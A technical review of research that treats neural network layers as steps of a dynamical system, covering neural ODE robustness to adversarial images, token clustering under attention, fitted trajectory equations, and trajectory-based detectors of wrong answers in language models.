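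If neighbouring layers had nearly the same Jacobian, a layer's output directions would overlap about as much with the directions the next layer stretches most as with the directions it stretches most itself. In Llama's late layers, the overlap within a layer was above 0.5, but the overlap between neighbours was close to the 0.016 expected by chance. The strongest effects of neighbouring layers are therefore largely unrelated, contrary to the ODE view. As with the angle between updates, random differences between layers could hide a smaller shared part. Averaging the Jacobians of several neighbouring layers before comparing them would be a fairer test of the kind of ODE limit Chizat describes.

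Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians together to see how a change in the first layer affects the last. They summarise the product by its effective rank, which counts directions weighted by their share of the total squared stretching. It was 6.7 in Llama, out of 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo, it was 326 before training and about 42 afterwards. Effective rank cannot establish their claim that only about seven of Llama's directions survive. If a network stretched one direction 100-fold and passed 4,000 others through unchanged, its effective rank would be about 19, even though no direction was lost. The dominant directions can also differ between inputs, so a low effective rank does not limit how many features the model can use across different texts.

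To find the cause, they split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a non-normal part. When they removed the non-normal part, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. They did this in a chain of linear approximations, not in the running model, so the result explains a property of the Jacobians but does not show that the model's answers depend on it. It also confirms that eigenvalues alone are a poor guide to how changes travel through these networks, as in the two-component example above.

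They also grouped the coordinates of the residual stream by how strongly their activity correlated. In OLMo, coordinates with links to several groups had a larger effect on the next state than other coordinates in 24 of 32 layers after training, and in none before. The typical difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Gemma, coordinates with links to several groups more often had a smaller effect.

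In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) found that attention and MLP sublayers expand small changes, while normalisation and skip connections counteract the expansion. This helps explain how a deep stack can contain expansive parts without changes growing out of control. However, Jacobians describe only very small changes, so they don't show whether a state returns to its path after a large one.

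These measurements show how training changes the layers' sensitivity, but not what any stretched direction means. Maheswaranathan and colleagues investigated the meaning of the slowest direction in the sentiment classifiers by calculating how far each word moved the state along it. A similar analysis of Llama would have to connect its few dominant directions to words, facts or candidate answers, and then check that moving the state along them has the expected effect.

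### Can trajectories that never cross resist attack?

An adversarial image is an image altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, found that neural ODEs resisted such images better than convolutional networks (CNNs) of about the same size. To build the neural ODE, they replaced a residual block in the CNN with an ODE and solved it in ten Euler steps. The table shows each model's accuracy on images it had classified correctly before the attack. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that raises the loss. Both models were trained on images with added random noise.

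| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | CNN | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| House numbers | 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% |

Yan and colleagues explain this by noting that trajectories of an ODE cannot cross. In one dimension, the trajectory of an altered input stays between those of its neighbours, so its end point is no farther off than theirs. Yan and colleagues argue that a CNN has no such bound.

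The argument that non-crossing trajectories make a network robust has a serious gap, because it doesn't limit how far apart neighbouring trajectories end up. Trajectories of dx/dt = 5x never cross, but after time 1 the distance between any two is about 148 times as large. In two or more dimensions, the trajectory of an altered input doesn't have to stay between two others. Trajectories also cannot cross when they start on opposite sides of a decision boundary, where a classifier has to be sensitive to small changes.

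Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, made a stronger theoretical claim, that small changes to the input stay small for all time in their ODE blocks. They built these blocks from pairs of weight matrices in which one is the negative transpose of the other, similar to Haber and Ruthotto's designs. On CIFAR-10, these networks appeared to resist PGD better than ordinary networks trained with TRADES, a method that includes adversarial images in training. They then switched to CW (Carlini–Wagner), which uses a different objective whose gradients are harder to obscure, and SPSA, which uses no gradients.

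| Model | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ODE blocks throughout | 89.36% | 61.62% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Stable ODE block in the first layer only | 91.57% | 62.35% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Ordinary network trained with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Only adaptive solvers, which choose their step sizes from an estimate of the error, gave apparent robustness. With fixed-step solvers, accuracy under PGD was 0% for both the stable design and an ordinary neural ODE. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changing step sizes distort the gradients that PGD follows, so the attack fails to find harmful changes that do exist.

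There are several possible reasons the theorem did not prevent this failure. It requires some damping, but the experiments used none. The proof bounds how far a state can move from the origin, which does not guarantee that two nearby states stay close. Even a theorem that did guarantee this would leave a classifier vulnerable if its correct answers had very small margins.

But adaptive steps cannot account for the original result, because Yan and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.1. The robustness advantage they reported may be real for the attacks they tried, but it was only about one percentage point on the ImageNet classes, and non-crossing does not explain it. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) found that a neural ODE's robustness on handwritten digits varied between Runge–Kutta solvers of the same order. This adds to the doubt, because sufficiently accurate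 solvers should give about the same result if robustness comes from the flow itself.

Neural ODEs did worse in later tests. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested them on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. An ordinary neural ODE kept 1.33% accuracy, and an improved design by Yan and colleagues, which trains states to settle by the end, kept 4.06%. The paper's own design, SODEF, which draws states towards stable resting points, kept 79.10%.

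Independent testing did not confirm SODEF's advantage. Its designers had also added it to a classifier trained with TRADES and reported that accuracy under attack rose from 53.69% to 57.76%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) tested the SODEF version on images made by attacking the plain TRADES classifier, and found it less accurate than the plain classifier.

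Limiting how much differences between states can grow is sounder than relying on trajectories not crossing. *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, by Murari and Sherry, describes classifiers with layers that bring states closer together, in some designs combined with layers that move them apart. These classifiers resist adversarial changes better than similar unconstrained networks but are less accurate on unaltered images.

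## Clusters, attractors and laws of motion in transformers

Attention lets the tokens of a text affect one another, so a transformer's states resemble interacting particles more than a single moving point. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, trace this comparison to a 2019 paper by Yiping Lu and others, and prove that attention alone can make tokens cluster. Other researchers have looked for clusters, attractors and simple equations of motion in trained models.

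### Why attention pulls tokens together

Geshkovski and colleagues start from a transformer with attention and skip connections but nothing else. Token i moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j, and the value matrix V determines what one token passes to another. An ordinary attention sublayer is an Euler step of size 1 along this equation. Without normalisation the states can grow without limit, so the theorems in this first paper describe rescaled states. If V has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, for example, the tokens gather on at most three parallel planes, under a condition on the attention weights.

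Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, add normalisation by keeping every state at length 1. Only the part of the update at right angles to xᵢ then counts, so tokens turn but do not grow. In the simplest version V is the identity, and the attention shares depend on how similar two tokens are:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

The number β sets how strongly a token's attention favors tokens similar to it. From almost every starting arrangement, the tokens converge to a single point as time goes to infinity, for any β ≥ 0, any number of tokens and a state with at least three dimensions. This theorem assumes the same weights at every depth, one attention head, no MLPs, and tokens that can all attend to each other.

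It is easiest to see why tokens cluster when they all start in one hemisphere. Attention shares are always positive, so when V is the identity, every token pulls every other token towards itself. The outermost token can only move inwards, and the group shrinks to a point. This argument works whatever fixed weights determine which tokens attend to which, but it depends heavily on V, because tokens would repel each other if V were minus the identity.

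The collapse time depends on β. Suppose two tokens start at right angles to each other, with no other tokens present, and one layer is one unit of time. With β = 1, the angle between them initially shrinks at about 31° per layer. With β = 10, it initially shrinks at about 0.005° per layer, and the tokens take roughly 1,100 layers to merge. Tokens that start closer together merge much sooner. In simulations, Geshkovski and colleagues therefore see several clusters form quickly and persist for a long time before they merge. They could not explain this intermediate stage mathematically, although it matters more for a network with 30 or 100 layers than the final collapse.

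Language models also use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that the tokens still collapse to one point if V is the identity. The first token attends only to itself, so it never moves, and all the others converge to its position. Here too, several clusters can last for a very long time before the tokens collapse.

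*Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) shows that with a more general V, later tokens don't have to end up at either end of the direction that V stretches most, and more than two clusters can form. If a token attends strongly enough to itself, its pull on itself can balance the pull from earlier tokens at some other point. In one example, three tokens in a plane settle in directions at least 90° apart. So even in this simplified model, we cannot infer the number of clusters or their positions from the eigenvalues of V.

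### Clusters in trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues tested whether tokens cluster in ALBERT XLarge, an early language model that uses the same weights in every layer. They fed it a paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the cosine between every pair of tokens. The share of pairs with cosines near 1 grew through layer 24, the last one, and grew further when they ran the same layer up to 48 times. ALBERT has MLPs and several attention heads, so clustering also occurs outside the simplified model. But they used a single prompt, and 48 layers is twice the depth the model was trained for.

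Two posts on the forum LessWrong, *transformers resist their own architecture* and *Part 1*, extend the test to more models and prompts and compare trained weights with random ones. The table shows the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base, at its normal 12 layers | Trained | About 0 |
| ALBERT base, run for longer | Trained | Rises to about 1 |
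| ALBERT XLarge, up to 48 layers | Trained | Below 0.30 |
| ALBERT base | Random | 1 by about layer 3 |
| GPT-2 small | Trained | Reaches 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | Trained | 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 large | Random | About 0.75 |

The posts conclude that the architecture drives tokens together and that training produces weights that counteract this. In theory, a measure of the tokens' overall similarity should rise steadily. It generally did so with random weights, but never with trained ones. This makes sense for a language model, which has to predict a different next word at each position. If all its tokens merged, it would make the same prediction everywhere.

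High cosines are weak evidence of attraction, though. If every state is the sum of the same vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with all of these vectors at right angles to one another, then any two states have a cosine of 0.9 even if the individual vectors never move. Random weights could produce such a shared vector. When attention is spread evenly over the text, each attention sublayer adds nearly the same average to every token, whether or not V makes tokens attract one another. Subtracting the average state before comparing tokens would help distinguish a shared offset from clustering.

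The posts also used an algorithm that can form a cluster from as few as two similar tokens. It put about half of the tokens in clusters and found around 50 clusters in each trained model. We would still need to know what the tokens in a cluster have in common, and whether moving a token between clusters changes the output predictably.

### Rotations and returns in Llama

In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B rather than starting from an idealised equation. They measured the stream at the last token of each of 1,000 text samples, before each of the model's 64 sublayers, and tracked its 4,096 coordinates, which they call units.

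Fernando and Guitchounts found that a unit's values before successive sublayers had correlations above 0.8 across samples, even in the earliest layers, and that the correlations rose with depth. They did not expect this continuity, because nothing in the architecture gives individual coordinates a special meaning. But the skip connection alone makes successive states similar. If an update is uncorrelated with the state and has three quarters of its standard deviation across samples, the correlation is already 0.8, so the result doesn't show that the updates vary smoothly.

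They also plotted each unit's value against its slope, or how fast the value changes from one sublayer to the next. The paths made an average of 10.74 full rotations over the network. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the average fell to about zero. They compare the paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are loops that a system can follow but tends to drift away from.

Any signal that rises and falls will circulate clockwise in such a plot, however irregular it is and whatever produced it. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot while the value rises, because the slope is positive, and left in the lower half while the value falls. A sine wave, for example, traces an ellipse.

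A random walk is enough to explain the number of rotations. Suppose a unit's 63 successive changes are independent, normally distributed random numbers of the same typical size, and we estimate the slope at each point in the usual way, as half the difference between the next value and the previous one. The direction of the path then turns clockwise by about 64° per point on average, or about 11 rotations over the 64 sublayers.

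The shuffle control does not rule out accumulation as the source of the rotations. If we keep each value paired with its original slope and shuffle the pairs, the path is equally likely to turn either way, so the average rotation is zero for any signal. If we instead shuffle the values and then recalculate the slopes, even completely random values produce more than ten rotations. A control could separate computation from accumulation by replacing the real updates with random ones of the same size. Since a random walk gives nearly the measured number of rotations, they are not evidence that the units compute anything by rotating.

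Fernando and Guitchounts came closer to testing for attractors when they displaced states. They moved the state to points on a grid in the plane where the states vary most, then tracked its path through the later layers. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the path came partly back towards the normal one. After displacements at layer 0, it often ended far away. It also stayed far away after displacements at layer 31, but almost no layers remain after that to correct it.

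These displacements were severe because building a whole state from a point in a plane erases whatever the prompt had contributed in the other 4,094 dimensions. A path can return to its normal place in the plane without the state regaining that information. Showing that the model had corrected an error would also require checking whether its next-word predictions recovered.

In their 2026 follow-up, Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the layers' Jacobians by passing the last token alone through each layer. This leaves out the interactions between tokens, which are the basis of the particle model.

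### Fitting an equation to the trajectories

Another approach is to fit an equation of motion directly to recorded states. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. The trajectories formed a tight bundle around a common path. When they kept only the 256 most important directions after each layer, the next-word probabilities stayed fairly close to the originals, with a difference about 10% as large as that between unrelated texts.

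Their equation predicts the state at layer t + τ from the state at layer t:

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + noise

The columns of R(t) are the principal directions of the cloud of states at layer t. The equation takes a state's coordinates along these directions, multiplies each by the factor Λ by which the cloud has grown in that direction, and rotates the result to match the principal directions at the later layer. The noise is the difference between this prediction and the actual state. It was close to normally distributed, and its variance grew by about 20% per layer.

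Sarfati and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell predicted states from real ones. It was right only 46–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of equation fitted Llama 2, Mistral and two small Llama 3.2 models, except at the last layer in Mistral and Llama 3.2. It did not fit GPT-2 with random weights, whose trajectories followed nearly straight, parallel paths, so training changes how the states move.

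The match between the clouds is less impressive than it looks, because R and Λ come from the real clouds at both layers, which guarantees that the predicted cloud has the right size along each principal direction. If the network had shuffled the positions of all the prompts, the equation would still have predicted the right cloud but got almost every individual prompt wrong.

For individual prompts, the size of the error depended on the layer being predicted but not on how many layers the prediction skipped, so predicting a layer from the one before it was no more accurate than predicting it from ten layers back. Sarfati and colleagues turned their rule into a continuous equation with random noise. With the values for GPT-2, this equation adds only about a sixth of the variance they measured for a one-layer prediction, because their derivation keeps only the growth of the variance. A simulated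 cloud can still look right because the linear part already gives it the right shape.

The equation describes the average movement well, but the differences between prompts are largely in the noise. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the true meaning may lie in this individual variability. Even random strings of tokens followed a path close to that of real text, although a linear classifier could tell the two apart at every layer. An equation for the average movement therefore can't explain why "Once upon a time" and a line of Thoreau lead to different next words.

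### Curvature, noise and what a token keeps

In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) tested whether a linear equation is enough to describe how token representations change through the layers. Quemy followed one average trajectory for each token (a word or word piece) in the vocabulary. The trajectory for "dog" is the average of the states at every position where "dog" comes next, for example at "the" in "he walked the dog". This gave 25,268 trajectories through Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model. Quemy scored each equation on tokens left out of the fit.

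With the states reduced to 16 dimensions, an equation with squares and products of the coordinates fit better than a linear one at every layer, explaining a median of 0.83 of the variance compared with 0.69. In Pythia-410M, it also fit better at all 24 layers, with 0.83 compared with 0.76. With 64 dimensions, the advantage shrank in the smaller model, to 0.85 compared with 0.81, and disappeared in the larger one, probably because there were too few trajectories to fit so many coefficients.

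A linear movement can look curved when we see only some of its dimensions. Suppose all the points lie on the curve y = x², and a layer moves each point from x to x + y. This rule is linear, but if we see only x, it appears to become x + x². To check for this effect, Quemy applied an artificial flow that was linear in all 768 dimensions to the real states. After reduction to 16 dimensions, the quadratic equation again did better than the linear one at all 12 layers, with 88% of its original margin. When Quemy replaced the real states with normally distributed ones, the quadratic equation did not do better at any layer. Most of the apparent curvature therefore came from how the real states were distributed.

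In the full 768 dimensions, only about 3% of the movement of the average trajectories was nonlinear. For 64,000 individual states, the median was 17%. The method recovered only 55–62% of a nonlinear term that Quemy planted as a check, so both figures include a correction for what it misses. Averaging over many contexts evidently removes most of the nonlinearity, so a law fitted to averages can make the layers look simpler than they are for any particular text.

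A linear law in 768 dimensions is also hard to read, because it has about 590,000 coefficients per layer. It explained only 57–91% of the variance in the average trajectories' steps. Some of the remaining variance is sampling error for rare words, and some must depend on the other tokens in the text, which an equation for one token at a time leaves out.

Quemy also tested whether layers push states towards regions where many other states already lie, as we might expect if clustering were the main process. The movement pointed towards higher density for 48% of tokens, and for 49% when Quemy paired each movement with the density around a different token. The same test gave 100% in artificial flows built to follow the density, so it should have detected a strong effect. This is good evidence that these layers do not simply gather the vocabulary into its densest regions. It doesn't refute the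 particle model, which is about tokens in the same text, because Quemy measured density across words from all the texts together.

The states may still move downhill on some other landscape. The best landscape Quemy could fit accounted for 55–96% of what the quadratic equation explained, depending on the layer, and the remainder was rotation. Reducing the dimensions can itself create rotation, up to 23% in a flow that had none. The landscape also differed from layer to layer, so a low point at one layer need not be a low point at the next.

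Predicting a whole trajectory is a harder test than predicting a single step. Quemy started each token at its real first state and applied the fitted equation 12 times, with new random noise at each step. The simulated tokens bunched together, with only 53% of the real spread halfway through the network and about a quarter after the final layer.

The likely reason is that the "noise" includes differences between tokens that persist across layers. If a real token deviates from the average movement in the same direction at every layer, its deviations add up, while deviations drawn afresh at random for each layer mostly cancel. When Quemy gave each simulated token one real token's sequence of deviations, the spread rose to 93–119% of the real value at every layer except the last. As in the equation of Sarfati and colleagues, the part labelled as noise contains much of what distinguishes one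 token from another.

### Replacing layers with a few repeated blocks

A more demanding test of a simplified description is to run it in place of the network and see whether it still works. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv2, a vision transformer that turns images into features for many tasks. They replaced its 12 layers with two, three or four blocks, each applied several times in a row.

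They measured how similar the states were at every pair of layers and divided the network into stretches of similar layers, one for each block. They then trained each block to reproduce the original network's states at every layer in its stretch. They call the result Raptor. The table compares it with the original network and a smaller version of DINOv2. For all three, a linear readout turns the features into answers.

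| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Labelling each part of an image (higher is better) | Error in estimating distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, original | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

Three blocks kept about 98% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet. They did less well on tasks that need detail from every part of the image, where even four blocks were worse than the smaller DINOv2. The repeated blocks seem to capture the network's ability to recognise the main object better than its ability to describe the whole scene.

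The training also showed that single-step predictions can be misleading. When Jacobs and colleagues trained the blocks only to predict the next state from the correct current one, the three-block model was 3.9% accurate, because small errors built up as each block received its own earlier output. Training the blocks on their own outputs as well raised accuracy to 72.7%, and further changes raised it to 83.0%. An equation that predicts each step of a language model's trajectory well might fail in the same way if run for the whole depth.

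Some evidence suggests that Raptor's stretches of layers are real. Exchanging layers within a stretch preserved accuracy, while exchanging them between stretches destroyed it. On CIFAR-100, the chosen boundaries were often better than random ones by more than one standard deviation. Networks that had skipped random layers during training were also easier to imitate, which we would expect if skipping layers encourages neighbouring layers to do similar things.

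However, a network can be easy to imitate without having learned a repeated procedure. Raptor reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. This explanation is less plausible for DINOv2 because of the accuracy on image classification, which a block that simply copied its input forward would not achieve. Each block also receives a signal for the layer it should imitate, so it does not apply exactly the same function at every step. Adding this signal raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points early in development.

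Raptor supports the idea that depth is time, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 is close to an ODE, because a repeated block can still take large steps. The repetition does let researchers look for fixed points, as they do in recurrent networks.

Jacobs and colleagues did look for attractors, but in the original DINOv2. Its state vectors grow longer with depth, so they studied only the vectors' directions. The directions moved gradually towards their final values, images of the same class ended up near each other, and slightly displaced paths bent back towards the originals. The movement towards final values is partly guaranteed, because every path must reach its own end point. The bending back may partly reflect the vectors' growing length, since a displacement of constant size changes the direction of a longer vector less.

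The token that the classifier relies on most turned sharply in the last few layers, so it had not settled at an attractor before the readout. The model also has only three blocks across 12 layers, so each block runs about four times, too few to show whether its states would settle. Running the last block many more times, as Lagzi did with a digit classifier, would be a better test.

Other researchers have trained vision transformers with repeated blocks from the start. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026), a model with a single block reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.9% for a standard model with ten times as many parameters. With a narrower state, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 68.1%, and extra repetitions did not close the gap. Repetition can therefore replace separate layers if the state is wide enough, but this does not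 mean ordinary training leads to repetition.

*One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) comes closer to the ODE view by using a single block whose MLP changes continuously with depth. This resembles a vector field that varies smoothly with time.

Raptor passes the prediction test for ImageNet, since its accuracy is measured on images it did not train on, but it does much worse on the computation test. Each of its blocks is as large as an original DINOv2 layer, with about seven million weights. Someone who wants to know why the network recognises a particular bird has three blocks to understand instead of 12 layers, but each block is no easier to read than a layer.

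## Whether trajectories account for right and wrong answers

The equations of motion fitted to language models describe the average path but treat much of what distinguishes one text from another as noise. Two studies from 2026 look for differences between the trajectories of right and wrong answers. A third uses a continuous-depth limit to derive a known weakness of language models, their poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt.

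A trajectory can help us spot errors without supporting the ODE view. A method that reads several layers has more information than one that reads a single layer, whether or not the states move smoothly between layers. One way to check whether a result depends on treating depth as time is to treat the layers as a labelled but unordered collection and see if the result still holds.

### A classifier that reads displacements

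Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, gave a language model a question followed by one candidate answer. One question is about a planet that rotates faster after a meteorite impact, and the correct answer is that its days will become shorter. For each token and layer, they recorded the displacement, the change that the layer makes to the residual stream. They joined the displacements into one sequence, with all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on. A small LSTM used this sequence to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They left the language model unchanged.

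They used displacements because a state contains a lot of information about the text's wording, much of which stays the same from layer to layer. A classifier trained on states may learn the wording of one dataset and fail on another. Subtracting one layer's state from the next layer's removes whatever did not change.

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, with up to nine datasets of questions about science, everyday situations and short passages. Damirchi and colleagues trained the displacement classifier on one dataset, tested it on the others, and compared it with a linear probe trained on the middle layer's state at the last token of the answer. In Llama, the classifier did better than the probe on unfamiliar datasets for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points on average. In Qwen, it did better by 9 to 17 points for all three training sets they tried.

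The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scored 96.91% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. This score looks suspicious because the classifier trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.05%. Without BoolQ, the ARC-Challenge classifier's average advantage over the probe falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Damirchi and colleagues first tried simpler measures of motion, including speed (the length of each displacement), acceleration, total distance and the cosine between successive displacements. Speed did best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own choices. The results for Qwen were even less consistent, even though the researchers used the correct answers to guide the analysis. These results don't count against the ODE view, which doesn't predict that right answers move faster or more smoothly than wrong ones, but they do rule out the simplest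 way the shape of a path might have explained errors.

The most informative results come from changing the classifier's input. The table shows average accuracy in Llama on datasets other than the training set.

| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at one layer and token (linear probe) | 70.49% | 71.00% | 65.11% |
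| One layer, all tokens | 70.41% | 70.78% | – |
| All layers, last token | 73.68% | 76.08% | – |
| All displacements, without their order | 73.17% | 72.75% | 72.70% |
| All displacements, in order | 79.31% | 76.34% | 76.83% |
| All states, in order | 83.62% | 76.55% | 69.85% |

Reading many layers clearly helps, but it is less clear that displacements are better than states. The classifier that read states did better than the one that read displacements with one training set, about equally well with another, and worse with the third. A similar test on toxic language gave similar results. In four models, reading the whole trajectory of states beat the probe by 2 to 18 points on an unfamiliar dataset, while replacing states with displacements changed accuracy by −1.2 to +2.2 points.

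Removing order lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points, so order seems to matter too. But this also removed information about which layer and token each displacement came from, and about the order of the words. A fairer test of whether depth acts like time would shuffle the layers in the same way for every example and retrain the LSTM. If accuracy stayed the same, the classifier would need information about which layer made each change, but not about which layer came next.

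### Adding the state's location

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), by researchers at the same institute in Adelaide, argues that displacements leave out important information, because the same change can mean different things in different places. For example, under dx/dt = x², the states 1 and −1 both start moving right at speed 1, but the first goes to infinity and the second approaches zero.

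The point applies to any layered network, because each correction depends on the state it starts from. But the full sequence of displacements contains more information than the motion at one moment, since adding them up gives every later state relative to the starting one. If location helps a great deal, that is probably because the LSTM does not recover it well from the displacements, even though they contain most of it.

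The new detector combines three parts:

- The motion part is the LSTM of Damirchi and colleagues, which reads displacements from all layers and tokens.
- The direction part reads which way the state points, ignoring its length, at six layers for each token of the answer.
- The region part reads the same six layers at the answer's last token, and replaces what it finds with the nearest of 128 learned codes. It therefore records only roughly where the state is.

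The researchers restricted the location parts in this way to keep them from learning the wording of answers. To check this, they tried to predict the wording from what each part passes on, and could explain at most 0.9% of the variance in wording, compared with 8.6% from the state that a probe reads.

A question counted as correct only if the right answer scored higher than every wrong one. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on seven reasoning datasets that the detector had not been trained on.

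| Training set | Single-layer probe | Motion only | Motion and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

Adding location gives a large and consistent gain, which widening the motion part did not match. On four of the datasets, the motion-only detector with 25.7 million parameters still scored about ten points below the combined detector with 5.1 million.

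The study also weakens the earlier case for displacements. This time the researchers chose the probe's layer using held-out data, instead of always using the middle one. Averaged over three training sets, the motion-only detector was 2.7 points ahead of the probe in Llama, 2.5 points behind in Qwen3-30B, and level with it in Qwen2.5-14B, where Damirchi and colleagues had found a large advantage for displacements. When trained and tested on ARC-Challenge in Llama, the displacement classifier scored 62.2%, compared with 82.17% in the original study, perhaps because the two studies score answers differently.

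To see what each part contributes, the researchers trained a version in which every part gives its own score. They trained it on ARC-Challenge and tested it on four datasets, two of which are about factual errors.

| Dataset | Motion | Direction | Region | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4% | 73.2% | 64.7% | 75.1% |
| Story Cloze | 81.6% | 94.8% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| FACTOR-expert | 40.3% | 69.5% | 41.1% | 57.2% |
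| VitaminC | 60.3% | 53.1% | 55.9% | 65.0% |

The direction part alone came within two points of the full detector on the two reasoning datasets and beat it by 12 points on FACTOR-expert. It uses which layer each state came from but not the order of the layers, so we could rearrange the six layers and retrain it without losing anything. Most of the signal on these three datasets therefore does not depend on treating depth as time. The exception is VitaminC, where the detector checks a claim against a piece of evidence and motion did best. Motion alone also got 281 VitaminC questions right that both location parts got wrong.

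Which layers the detector reads matters more than how many. When the location parts read six layers from the middle third of the network, average accuracy on the reasoning datasets was 75.6%, compared with 63.7% for the early third, 69.5% for the late third and 74.0% for all 32 layers. This fits with different depths doing different work, but it is little evidence on whether the states move smoothly between them.

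### From detecting errors to explaining them

Neither study changed the model's states to see whether its answers changed, so neither confirmed a cause. Damirchi and colleagues name such interventions as a next step and acknowledge that the features their LSTM uses remain implicit. The 128 regions are easier to inspect. Knowing only which region a Story Cloze ending falls in, we can correctly label it right or wrong 88.2% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But we would still have to find out what the endings in a region have in common.

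There is also reason to doubt that the detectors measure what determines the model's answers. Across eight reasoning datasets, Llama gave the right answer the highest probability 55.1% of the time, while the combined detector picked it 73.1% of the time. So for at least 18% of questions, the states contained enough information to identify the right answer, but the model gave a wrong answer a higher probability. In those cases, whatever the detector measured did not determine the model's choice. On three of the four factual datasets, however, the model's own probabilities were more accurate than the detector.

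The model also read answers supplied by the datasets in these tests instead of writing its own, so the trajectories show how it processes a right or wrong statement, which may differ from how it makes a mistake. An intervention could test whether the detector had found a cause by moving the state of a wrong answer to a region typical of right ones. If it had, the model should then give that answer a higher probability, and a random move of the same size should not have this effect.

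### Deriving "lost in the middle" from a flow

Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Accuracy plotted against the information's position forms a U. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) look for the origin of this pattern in a continuous model of the transformer, using a four-step derivation.

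1. They replace the layers with a flow, and the tokens with a continuous position that runs from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end. Attention at position p becomes an integral over all positions from 0 to p. The network's states approach the solution of a single ODE as depth grows, provided that the layers' weights approach a single function of depth.
2. They measure the influence of a position by how strongly the loss responds to a small change there. Let P_t(q) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at position q and depth t. It obeys an equation that runs backwards from the output, like the companion vectors in the control view of training. The influence of q is the average of ‖P₀(q)‖² over the data.
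3. They split the gradient at the input into three parts:

   P₀(q) = P_T(q) + ∫₀ᵀ ∫_q¹ K_t(p, q)ᵀ P_t(p) dp dt + local terms

The first part of the influence is the gradient at the output, which the skip connections pass straight back. If the loss depends only on the last token, this part favours the end of the prompt. In the second part, K describes how attention carries a change at position q to a later position p. Early positions have more positions after them, so this part can favour the start. The local terms come from the MLPs and from each token's effect on its own attention. The influence is U-shaped if the first part is strong enough at the end, the second is strong enough at the start, all the terms are weak enough in the middle, and the parts don't cancel.

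Huan and Yuan say that the architecture does not guarantee a U-shaped pattern of influence. If the value matrices are zero, attention passes nothing on, so the causal mask gives early tokens no advantage. If the loss counts all positions equally, skip connections alone do not favour the end. Cancellation can even reverse the pattern. For example, if the first part is (1, ½, 1) at the start, middle and end, and the second is (−1, ½, −1), their sum is (0, 1, 0). Each part is largest in magnitude at the two ends, but all the combined influence is in the middle.

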